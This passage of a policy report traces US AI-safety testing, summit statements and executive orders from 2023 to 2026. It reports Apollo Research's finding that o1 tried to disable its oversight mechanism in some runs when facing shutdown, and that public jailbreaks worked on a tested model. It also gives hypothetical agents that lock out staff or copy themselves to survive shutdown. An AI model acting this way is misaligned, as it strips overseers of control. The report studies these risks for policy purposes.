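- the strength of the safeguards that stop the model from answering harmful requests.

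The institutes compared the new Claude with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. It solved 32.5% of US AISI's hacking exercises, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. UK AISI used different exercises and found a small improvement. The new Claude succeeded 36% of the time on the exercises that UK AISI rated as suitable for a cybersecurity apprentice, compared with 29% for the best of the other models.

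The results on safeguards were more worrying, because most of the publicly known "jailbreaks" US AISI tried worked on the version it tested. Jailbreaks are ways of wording a request so that a model answers when it should refuse. This tested directly for misuse, since a jailbreak needs a user who wants something forbidden.

The institutes then tested OpenAI's o1, which the company released on 5 December. The tests covered three of the same domains but left out safeguards, and the institutes published the results on 18 December. o1 solved 45% of US AISI's 40 hacking exercises, while the best of the other models solved 35%. It solved every exercise that any of the others had solved, plus three cryptography exercises that none of them had.

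All these figures are now of historical interest because later models have far surpassed both systems. The institutes also had only a short time to test each model and described their findings as preliminary. A more persistent tester might have got better results from the same models.

### How far software tasks stand in for autonomy

Software and AI development was the domain closest to autonomy, which neither test had as a domain of its own. US AISI gave the model a program that trains a small AI system and asked it to make that system better or faster. The model had to read the code, decide what to change, run experiments and correct its own mistakes. On a scale where 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant the best improvement people had achieved, the upgraded Claude averaged 57%, against 48% for the best comparison model. In December, o1 averaged 48%, about the same as its best competitor.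 The upgraded Claude had a smaller lead on UK AISI's programming tasks, succeeding on 66% of them, against 64% for the best comparison model.

Autonomous misbehaviour would usually require the skills that these tasks measure. An agent that cannot finish long technical work when told to is unlikely to install itself on a new server or sabotage a project without getting caught. In UK AISI's later results, scores on self-replication and software tasks rose together over two years, which suggests that the skills are related. The tests are also relevant to how fast AI might improve, since a model good at machine-learning research could help to build its successor.

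But the tests left out much of what a model would need in order to act against its operators. The model did not have to obtain money or computing power, get its weights past a company's security, or hide its actions from a supervisor. The tests also measured only capability. The testers chose the goal, and a high score meant the model had pursued it well. A perfectly obedient model and one that regularly ignored its limits could have had the same score if both were good at improving code.

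Tests of propensity existed by then. OpenAI's report on o1 included some by Apollo Research, a London group that studies deception by AI systems. In one experiment, Apollo told o1 to pursue a goal at all costs and let it find evidence that it would be shut down for doing so. The model tried to switch off the mechanism monitoring it in 5% of runs. Apollo had designed the situation to provoke this, so the figure does not estimate how often o1 would misbehave in normal use. But the result was evidence about what the model might do, which neither of the institutes' joint reports provided.

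### The TRAINS taskforce

On 20 November 2024, the day after the Claude results came out, the Commerce Department announced an interagency group to test AI models for threats to national security. The group, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), was chaired by US AISI. Its first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop new tests and carry out red-teaming together.

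The taskforce's announced subjects were radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, and conventional military capabilities, with "and more" leaving room for others. The named subjects closely match what the member agencies already knew about, and none of the agencies had long experience with software that works against its operators. US AISI was probably the most likely member to add that subject, because Biden's national security memorandum had told it four weeks earlier to test models for "system autonomy" as well as for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

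## What did the October 2024 national security memorandum mean by system autonomy?

The instruction for US AISI to test for "system autonomy" comes from section 3.3 of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Biden signed on 24 October. There, Biden made US AISI the government's main point of contact for AI developers and told it to build a lasting ability to test their most advanced models before release. The tests would cover "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy", and other risks as appropriate.

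An official described the memorandum as a "formal charter" for the institute in the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024), held the evening before publication. But the tests were voluntary, so a developer could still refuse to hand over a model.

### What the tests should look for

The memorandum's definitions section does not define system autonomy. Section 3.3(e)(i) comes closest to explaining it. That section gave US AISI 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests had to assess whether models could help with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons, and also whether they could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities".

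The first of these phrases fits two different situations. Suppose an extortionist tells an agent to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom. The agent finds a weak point, gets in, encrypts the files and sends the demand without further help. It has carried out malicious behaviour autonomously, but this is misuse, because the malice is the extortionist's. Now suppose the hospital uses an agent to reorganise its records, and the agent locks the staff out so that they cannot interrupt the job. Nobody asked it to do that, so this is autonomous misbehaviour.

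The word "malicious" fits the extortionist better than the agent that locks out the hospital's staff, which is only trying to finish its work. Elsewhere, the memorandum applies the word to people, as in "malicious actors", or to what people do with a model, as in "malicious use". It also warns that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lack protections, which seems a better description of the agent.

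There is also evidence for the broader reading. In its next paragraph, the memorandum lists "the automation of offensive cyber operations" alongside the development of biological and chemical weapons. It would hardly have needed a separate category for system autonomy if the term meant only a hacking attack that runs without help. The memorandum also calls the tests "safety testing", and its definition of AI safety covers the "unintended behavior of AI models" as well as malicious use and accidents.

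The second phrase, about automating the development of other models, resembles part of the G7 code of conduct, which had widened the self-replication item to include models that train other models. The memorandum does not mention self-replication by name, but the phrase probably covers it too, because a model that set up a working copy of itself would have deployed another model with the same capabilities.

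System autonomy most likely meant the ability to do harm without step-by-step human help, regardless of who or what initiated the harm. That definition would include both hospital cases, but it would not have helped US AISI tell them apart, because Biden asked only about models' "capabilities". The institute could have met the requirement by ordering a model to attack a practice network and recording how far it got. It did not have to give a model harmless work and watch for unrequested harm, although it could have chosen to, because the tests also had to cover "other risks identified by AISI".

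Officials did little to explain the term in public. When Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, launched the memorandum at the National Defense University, he said the main dangers were that rivals would deploy AI faster and that people would misuse it (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). He mentioned tests of how systems "might fail in the real world" but not models that act on their own. Reporters on the press call asked about autonomous weapons, unreliable chatbots and export controls, but not about system autonomy.

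Outside commentators said little about the term either. Lawfare listed it among the test subjects without explaining it, and AIP, which publishes science policy news, listed only the other three. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Experts Weigh in on President Biden's Artificial Intelligence National Security Memorandum* linked it to AI agents and to the risk of leaving the "human out of the loop", and called for more research.

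### Which agencies got which danger

The memorandum also gave other agencies testing tasks. Most of these were for classified tests that could use secret information about weapons and foreign attackers. The dates below count from the day Biden signed the memorandum.

| Danger | Who had to act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | NSA | Develop rapid classified tests of how far a model, "if misused", could speed up attacks | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
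| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Develop rapid tests, classified and unclassified | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Complete first evaluations of a frontier model | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Report to the president, then yearly | 270 days (21 July 2025) |
| Chemical and biological | Energy, Homeland Security and US AISI | Plan future classified tests for "deliberate" threats | 210 days (22 May 2025) |
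| Chemical and biological | Energy Department | Set up a pilot project able to run classified tests | 270 days (21 July 2025) |
| System autonomy | US AISI | Include it in voluntary, unclassified tests of at least two models | 180 days (22 April 2025) |

The memorandum's public text assigned testing for autonomy only to US AISI. Its classified annex could contain another assignment, but an official on the press call said the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats". Eight agencies, including the Defense and Energy Departments, had to prioritise research on AI safety. That research could have covered autonomous misbehaviour, since the definition of AI safety includes unintended behaviour, but the instruction set no deadline and did not require the agencies to test any particular model.

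The lack of classified tests for autonomy was probably not a great loss in itself. A tester needs secret information to judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear device is accurate, but not to see whether an agent exceeds its instructions. It mattered more that work on autonomy depended on US AISI, a small institute, while hacking and the weapons risks each had a large department whose staff would keep working on the subject if US AISI changed course.

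Even that institute received no clear instruction to tell companies how to test for autonomy. Section 3.3(e)(ii) gave it 180 days to issue guidance for developers. The required topics include measuring capabilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons and to automated hacking, preventing "malicious or improper use", and dealing with harassment and impersonation. Autonomy is not a required topic, although the institute was free to add it.

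### What US AISI delivered before Trump took office

The memorandum's earliest testing deadline was 120 days after signing, and Biden left office after 88 days, so US AISI did not miss any testing deadlines under his administration. Its joint pre-release test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet cannot have been a response to the memorandum, because NIST dates the model's release to 22 October, two days before Biden signed. The test of OpenAI's o1 came after the memorandum, but US AISI and UK AISI (2024) did not list autonomy among the test's three domains.

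Whether the o1 test covered any part of system autonomy depends on what the term means. The machine-learning tasks were relevant to a model that builds other models, and the hacking exercises measured part of what the extortionist's agent would need. Neither could have revealed an agent like the one that locked out the hospital's staff. US AISI may have run other tests without publishing them, since the memorandum required it to share results with the national security adviser and the developers, not with the public.

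The institute's other work in those weeks focused on misuse. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* described the TRAINS taskforce as carrying out the memorandum, but gave its aim as preventing "adversaries from misusing American innovation". The second draft of the institute's guidelines for developers was also limited to misuse.

### Human control over nuclear decisions

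US AISI's tests did not cover the government's own military and intelligence systems. Agencies had to evaluate those themselves under a companion document released the same day, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework prohibits some uses and attaches conditions to others.

One prohibition barred agencies from using AI to take people out of steps "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the ban beyond the launch order. An AI system that read radar data and warned the president of incoming missiles, with no officer checking the warning, would presumably break the rule, even if the president still made the decision. An officer could use AI to help read the data.

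This rule protects human control over a decision rather than over a model. It would be violated if a perfectly obedient system replaced the officer, but not if a system slanted its reports to get a particular response and an officer passed them on. The framework partly addresses slanted reports by telling agencies to train people not to rely too heavily on AI in "high-impact" uses. But even an attentive officer may be unable to detect a misleading report.

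Three weeks later, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same idea, the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025).

The framework came closer to addressing autonomous misbehaviour in its list of high-impact uses, which agencies could pursue if they took precautions. The list included malicious software designed to let AI rewrite code without human oversight in ways that risked "unintended performance", or to "spread autonomously". One example would be a government hacking tool that escaped its target network. Before using such a tool, an agency had to document how it might fail, test it in realistic conditions and arrange human oversight. However, AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) let an agency's chief AI officer waive any of these precautions for up to a year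 at a time, for instance if they would unacceptably impede critical operations. The waivers did not apply to the nuclear ban. For autonomous weapons, the framework left the rules to the existing Defense Department Directive 3000.09.

### How Trump replaced the memorandum

Revoking Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 did not automatically cancel the 2024 memorandum. Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance" in section 3(f). This wording suggests that Biden's text formally remained in force for the first 16 months of Trump's term, but it does not show that agencies still followed it.

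"Associated guidance" almost certainly includes the companion framework, including its nuclear rule. The public text of NSPM-11 has no equivalent rule, but Trump ordered a classified annex and a new policy on AI in national security systems, both within 90 days, and either could restore it. He also told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 so that AI systems "respect the chain of command", which the memorandum defines as a succession of "individuals". That keeps people responsible for decisions without requiring a person at any particular step. Small Wars Journal (2026) likewise found that Trump had kept the language on human accountability but dropped the requirements for several layers of review before deployment.

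Trump's new memorandum is clearer than the old one about control over the model itself. It requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines each word. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues a given set of objectives, so a misaligned system lacks it. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". If an army logistics agent started ordering supplies nobody had asked for, it would fail the steerability standard, but it would still meet the controllability standard if officers noticed and stopped it. Both standards apply even when no user is malicious. Agencies must also give priority to research on all four properties.

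The same section requires agencies to ensure, through their contracts, that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Four months earlier, Hegseth had threatened Anthropic over its limits on military use. The clause would protect the Pentagon if a supplier tried to enforce such limits by switching off a model. It could also delay a company that wanted to correct a misbehaving model, unless the contract allowed for emergencies.

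Critics and supporters of stricter rules interpret the change differently. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says that Trump pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights. The Arms Control Association sees the memorandum and the executive order of the same week as a sign of a "more cautious, custodial stance" towards the industry. Both can be right, because a government can relax the limits on its own use of AI while demanding more from the companies that supply it.

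The 2024 memorandum called for a civilian institute to examine commercial models before anyone used them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that NSPM-11 instead brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes it a contract term. This gives the standard more force, because agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate NSPM-11's policies. But the standard applies only to systems those agencies adopt. Trump did not address NSPM-11 to the Commerce Department, and its public text does not mention CAISI or direct anyone to test commercial models for system autonomy.

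## What did US officials say about loss of control at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris?

US officials negotiated statements on AI risk with other governments at international summits at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. The United States joined the first two statements, which both discuss AI systems escaping human control more clearly than Biden's Executive Order 14110 or his 2024 memorandum. But US officials hardly mentioned the subject in their own speeches.

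Unlike a treaty, a summit statement is not legally binding, and governments endorse it by letting the host list them as supporters. The host also has a large say in the wording, so a joint statement is weak evidence of what any one country cares about. A speech is better evidence, because officials choose what to put in it.

| Summit | Control in the joint text | Did the US join? | What US officials emphasised |
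|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Issues of control", beside misuse | Yes | Weapons, hacking and everyday harms |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Evading oversight, and replicating without approval | Yes | Safety science and work with allies |
| Paris, February 2025 | None | No | Opportunity and the costs of regulation |
| Delhi, February 2026 | None | Yes | Opposition to global governance |

### Misuse and "issues of control" at Bletchley

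The first summit opened on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which warns of substantial risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

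That sentence mentions both misuse and control problems, and links the control problems to misalignment. The executive order's clause on evading human control did not specify whether a person or a model did the evading. The Bletchley wording is less ambiguous, because an unintended control problem that concerns alignment must lie in the AI system.

The phrase "issues of control" in the Bletchley Declaration is vague. It could mean a chatbot that fails to follow some of its instructions or a system that nobody can switch off, and the governments gave no examples. They were "especially concerned by such risks" in cybersecurity and biotechnology, where most readers would think first of hackers and terrorists. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they would measure and reduce harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". The governments themselves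 planned shared research, national policies that could differ by country, and another meeting in 2024.

### How Harris used the word "existential"

Vice President Kamala Harris set out the American position that day at the US embassy in London (*Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). An existential threat usually means one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In the AI debates of 2023, people who used the phrase often meant that systems more capable than humans might escape human control.

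Harris spoke of cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and of "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions", and said people often called these the existential threats of AI. Both are forms of misuse. She did not mention a system that acts against its operators, which was the main fear of many of the people from whom she borrowed the term "existential".

She then used a series of rhetorical questions to extend the word "existential" to harms that AI was already causing. Her examples were an old man thrown off his healthcare plan by a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatened her with fake explicit photographs, a father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy flooded with disinformation.

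The photographs and the disinformation are again misuse. Harris also discussed unintended harm, since the errors in the healthcare and facial recognition cases could happen without anyone wanting them. But these systems make errors while doing the job people gave them, so the cases are closer to accidents than to autonomous misbehaviour.

Some critics complained that talk of catastrophe was drawing attention away from discrimination and fraud. Harris answered that AI safety should cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals. At Bletchley the next day, she told reporters that part of the American role in the meetings had been to insist on this (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris in Press Gaggle*). She also wanted civil society groups to have an equal voice.

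Harris did not name loss of control on either day, though a full spectrum of risks would logically include it. Reporters did not name it either, asking instead about the range of risks and disinformation in the coming elections, and then mostly about the war in Gaza.

US officials' most direct language that week about stopping a misbehaving system concerned the armed forces. Harris was seeking support for a US declaration on military AI. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), 31 other countries had joined it by then. Endorsing states agree that they should build in safeguards, such as the ability to deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. The declaration does not apply to a commercial model inside the company that made it.

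### Raimondo's half sentence, and a new institute

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo came closer than Harris to the summit's own wording. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) said the dangers of the most advanced AI were "due both to misuse and risks these systems may not operate as we intend". Systems that "may not operate as we intend" would cover both autonomous misbehaviour and ordinary errors by a model.

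She did not return to it. Late in the speech, she compared AI with nuclear weapons, for which rival powers had worked out mechanisms of assurance, and asked every country to "prevent misuse" and keep dangerous AI out of "the wrong hands". The comparison suits a danger that depends on who has the technology better than it suits a system that might misbehave even when its owner is careful.

Harris and Raimondo both announced US AISI during the trip. The Commerce Department set up the institute inside NIST to carry out work assigned to the department by Executive Order 14110, which does not name the institute. Raimondo promised places to test "both known risks and emerging risks at the frontier", a consortium with universities and companies, and a formal partnership with the British institute launched at the same summit.

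The White House gave the new institute the job of "evaluating and mitigating dangerous capabilities" without specifying which capabilities were dangerous. It was more specific about the technical guidance it wanted for regulators, which would cover watermarks, the authentication of human-made content, algorithmic discrimination, transparency and privacy. The institute's staff were therefore free to work on models that evade control, but had no instruction to do so until the October 2024 memorandum added "system autonomy" to their tests.

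### The Seoul ministers' paragraph on evading oversight

South Korea and Britain ran the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries, including the United States, and of the European Union met on the first day. They endorsed *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024), which supported the new safety institutes. They also endorsed an annex on research, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which describes safety as a key element of responsible innovation.

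The strongest language on control came from the ministers who met on the second day of the AI Seoul Summit. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Their examples were getting around safeguards, manipulation and deception, and "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission".

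Executive Order 14110 and the companies' 2023 commitments had addressed whether a model could copy itself. The ministers added whether it had permission. The same commands would be approved if an operator wanted a backup, but not if the agent ran them to survive a planned shutdown. The ministers' 2024 statement used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", which ARC Evals, a small testing group, had used for its tests the year before.

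The word "propensity" matters at least as much, because it covers what a model tends to do without being asked. The ministers used it again in their criteria for assessing risk, which list "capabilities, limitations and propensities" alongside safeguards and foreseeable misuse. They also acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly agentic models.

In the paragraph just before it, on chemical and biological weapons, the ministers could cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and a Security Council resolution. No treaty deals with software that deceives its operators, so on that subject they called for more empirical data and for work with developers on safeguards such as "meaningful human oversight".

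Governments planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the point at which risks become severe and define the capabilities that could bring a model to that point. They aimed to have proposals ready before the French summit. Press accounts emphasised different dangers. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* mentions only biological and chemical weapons in its opening summary and discusses evading oversight later. *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), a summary by the regulatory news service MLex, gives evading oversight as its only example of a severe risk. MLex also notes that China, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, attended the ministers' meetings but did not join their statement.

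US agencies did little to act on the paragraph their government had endorsed. Two months later, NIST dropped misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour from its generative AI profile, and US AISI limited its draft guidelines to misuse. The October memorandum did address autonomy, but it covered only models' capabilities, not their propensities.

The summit's British co-chair may have influenced the wording more than Washington did. UK AISI had studied autonomous systems from the start, while NIST was working through the tasks in Biden's executive order, and autonomous systems were not among them. The United States could also easily endorse the paragraph, since no agency had to act on it.

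### Raimondo's statement for Seoul

Raimondo contributed a written statement and a strategic vision for US AISI, both released as the summit began. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, she warned of "the very real dangers of AI" if people do not develop and deploy it responsibly, but did not name any of them. She mainly argued that "safety fosters innovation" and that societies which uphold human rights should write the rules for AI.

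The department's summary of the strategy is similarly general. US AISI would advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support other institutions in the field. The obstacles it identified included a lack of standard measurements for frontier models and "underdeveloped testing and validation methods". These make it hard to measure whether a model would evade oversight, but they also affect every other kind of test.

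Raimondo also announced a network of safety institutes, which would build on US AISI's links with institutes in Britain, Japan, Canada and Singapore and with the European AI Office. Its members would meet near San Francisco later in the year.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced a separate set of promises on 21 May. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, lists 16 organisations. Nine of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven included Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai.

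These promises were tougher on risk limits than the 2023 White House commitments, which had set none. Each company would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and would explain what it would do as a model approached them. The companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Under the Seoul text, a company might have to withhold a model that replicated easily, but only if it had set a threshold for replication.

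At Seoul, the companies restated the eight White House commitments almost item by item as "current best practices", but replaced the list of red-teaming subjects, which had included self-replication, with "severe and novel threats". Their risk assessments were to consider a model's "foreseeable use and misuse". The commitments did not mention evading oversight, autonomous replication or misalignment, all of which the ministers named the next day. When the UK government announced the commitments, it gave the misuse of technology "by bad actors" as its example of what the companies would measure.

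The Seoul promises let companies set their own thresholds. Google DeepMind's first safety framework had a threshold for replication and its 2025 revision did not, yet both were compatible with the promises. Companies were to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. US officials could therefore have asked for a threshold on loss of control, but no public record shows that they did.

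### San Francisco and Lima, November 2024

The Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of the network of safety institutes on 20 and 21 November 2024, as NIST had announced in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). Trump had won the presidential election two weeks earlier, so the hosts could promise little on behalf of the next government.

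Raimondo's speech there was the starkest of her term on this subject. She asked why anyone would choose to let AI replace people, and warned against letting ambition make us "sleepwalk into our own undoing". The warning could refer to loss of control, but it could equally refer to mass unemployment or a threat to global security, both of which she mentioned in the same passage.

The meeting's practical work was more modest. The institutes agreed on general principles for assessing risk, and they and their partners announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as fake images and voices. They also reported on a trial in which several institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for general academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in different languages. The aim was to find out whether laboratories in different countries could get comparable results,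 a sensible step before harder tests, and the trial produced no evidence about whether a model would evade oversight.

Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for prudence in developing military AI. Britain, France and the United States had made the nuclear pledge in 2022, and American officials presented China's agreement as new.

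The agreement came a year after Biden and Xi decided in California, in November 2023, to hold talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit, and the American delegation complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The two presidents' statement in Lima, like the nuclear rule in Biden's October framework, concerned human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, not control over an AI model.

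### What the United States refused to sign in Paris

France held the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, endorsed the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

The Paris statement is mostly about access to AI for poorer countries, jobs, energy use, competition and international governance. It does not mention loss of control, misalignment or systems that evade oversight, and it contains none of the risk thresholds that the Seoul ministers had hoped to propose by then. Its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and called for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other qualities.

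The Paris statement did not mention loss of control, so the American refusal to sign it cannot count as a rejection of language on the subject. A government worried about losing control of AI could even have refused to sign because of that omission. Britain also refused, and its reasons were partly of this kind. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security.

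The Trump administration published no comparable explanation. The best guide to its reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, criticised European rules on technology companies, and warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments. The speech and the politics of the moment suggest that his government was unlikely to sign a statement that China had endorsed and that called for more international governance. The administration was also avoiding the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" at home. No official gave these as the reasons.

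Vance conceded that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window", and he promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse". His speech was otherwise hostile to talk of risk. It covered misuse, at least by foreign governments, but not loss of control. Raimondo had asked why anyone would let AI replace people. Vance said that it never would, though he was talking about jobs.

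He also suggested that large incumbents might ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. It is fair to ask this about any regulated industry, but the answer does not help determine whether a particular risk is real, because a company can profit from a correct warning.

The make-up of the delegation was consistent with the speech. Reuters reported shortly before the summit that no US AISI staff would attend, and that some Commerce and Homeland Security officials had dropped their plans to go. White House science and technology advisers went instead. The institute's absence is weaker evidence than Vance's words, because the government was three weeks old and may not have decided what to do with the institute. But it meant that the officials who had tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and had hosted the network of AI safety institutes less than three months earlier, were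 not there to discuss their findings.

However, the United States was not responsible for dropping loss of control from the agenda. France had chosen a broader theme and called the meeting the AI Action Summit, and some 60 governments and organisations endorsed a closing text without the Seoul language. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". The *International AI Safety Report*, published less than two weeks earlier, discussed loss of control, and the governments could have drawn on it.

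### Delhi and the talks with China

Language about loss of control did not return at the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States endorsed the closing declaration this time, along with China and dozens of other countries. The declaration called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and mentioned voluntary measures by industry, but not systems that escape human oversight. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

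Loss of control has not clearly returned as a topic in the talks with China that Washington announced on 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi. According to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the two governments will set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Trump administration has adopted the term, and the web page of US AISI's successor now calls it NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. China's statement calls the talks simply an AI dialogue. Officials could use the incident channel to report a system that had escaped its operators' control or a cyberattack by criminals, but the announced terms do not commit them to discussing either.

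## What ended and what survived when the order was revoked in January 2025?

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110 on AI. Three days later he signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which dealt with the work agencies had already done under Biden's AI order.

The second order required Trump's advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken because of Executive Order 14110, and to identify any that might obstruct a new policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance". Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and grant any available exemptions in the meantime. This was less sweeping than Obama's instruction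 to rescind everything that implemented Bush's orders on rulemaking, because Biden-era work could survive if officials thought it compatible with the new policy. Work on weapons and hacking was easy to defend, since the policy names national security as one of its purposes.

Trump also gave his staff 60 days to revise two memoranda on how the government uses and buys AI, and 180 days to write an AI action plan.

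The 20 January order also required a separate review that covered the October 2024 memorandum. Trump's national security adviser had 45 days, until 6 March, to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. Trump did not replace the AI memorandum until June 2026, so either the adviser did not recommend rescinding it or Trump did not act quickly on the recommendation.

### The reasons Trump gave

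Trump did not explain in either order what he thought was wrong with Biden's account of dangerous models. He justified the 78 revocations by citing diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", and mentioned AI only when listing the revoked order by its title. In Executive Order 14179 he objected to policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

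The fact sheet issued with the second order, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), gives the same two reasons at greater length. In it, the White House accused Biden of "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" and of burdening companies. The fact sheet does not dispute that models might help people build weapons or break into networks, and it does not mention the definition of a dual-use foundation model or the evasion of human control. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise summarised the administration's objections as excessive burdens on companies and ideological bias.

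Both complaints appeared in the Republican platform of July 2024, two months before BIS published the proposed reporting rule. The platform promised to repeal a "dangerous" order that it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" (Defense One, 2024). The decision to revoke the order was therefore not a response to how BIS proposed to run the reporting system.

The complaint about burdens applied indirectly to the definition of dual-use foundation models. Executive Order 14110 mostly instructed agencies, and its main demand on AI developers was that they report on those models. But BIS had expected its reporting rule to take up little of the industry's time, so the objection makes more sense as one of principle, like Neil Chilson's argument that the president had no business demanding the reports at all. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz and its co-signatories had criticised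 the definition itself as too broad, but the White House did not repeat that criticism.

### What happened to each instrument

| Instrument | What happened to it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report on powerful models | Ended on 20 January 2025 | Trump revoked the order that created it |
| BIS's proposed rule | Lapsed | It had not become final when Trump took office |
| Definition of a dual-use foundation model | Ended with the order | A narrower category followed in June 2026 |
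| NIST's profile and draft guidelines | Became subject to review | Neither of Trump's orders names them |
| Company commitments of 2023 | Continued | They were the companies' own promises |
| Testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Kept | NIST later renegotiated its existing partnerships |
| TRAINS taskforce | Kept | CAISI now convenes it |
| US AISI | Kept under a new name and mission | The Commerce Department announced the change in June 2025 |
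| October 2024 memorandum | Remained formally in force | Trump replaced it in June 2026 |

The reporting duty was the only one of these that placed a legal obligation on companies, and it was the easiest to end because it existed only as an instruction from Biden to the Commerce Department. The Defense Production Act, which Biden had relied on, was unaffected. The Commerce Department's BIS had cited the Act, a 2012 executive order and Executive Order 14110 as its authority for the proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Trump revoked only the last of these, so BIS might still have had the legal power to finish the rule, but it was no longer under instruction to do so.

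If BIS had finished the rule before the inauguration, Trump would have found it harder to undo. BIS had copied Biden's full definition of a dual-use foundation model into the rule, including the clause on evading human control, so the definition would have remained in force without the order. Trump's officials would normally have had to repeal the rule formally, though they could have granted exemptions in the meantime. But BIS published its proposal only four months before Trump took office. According to Defense One, the order had already led to a final rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programmes, and revoking the order did not by itself cancel that rule.

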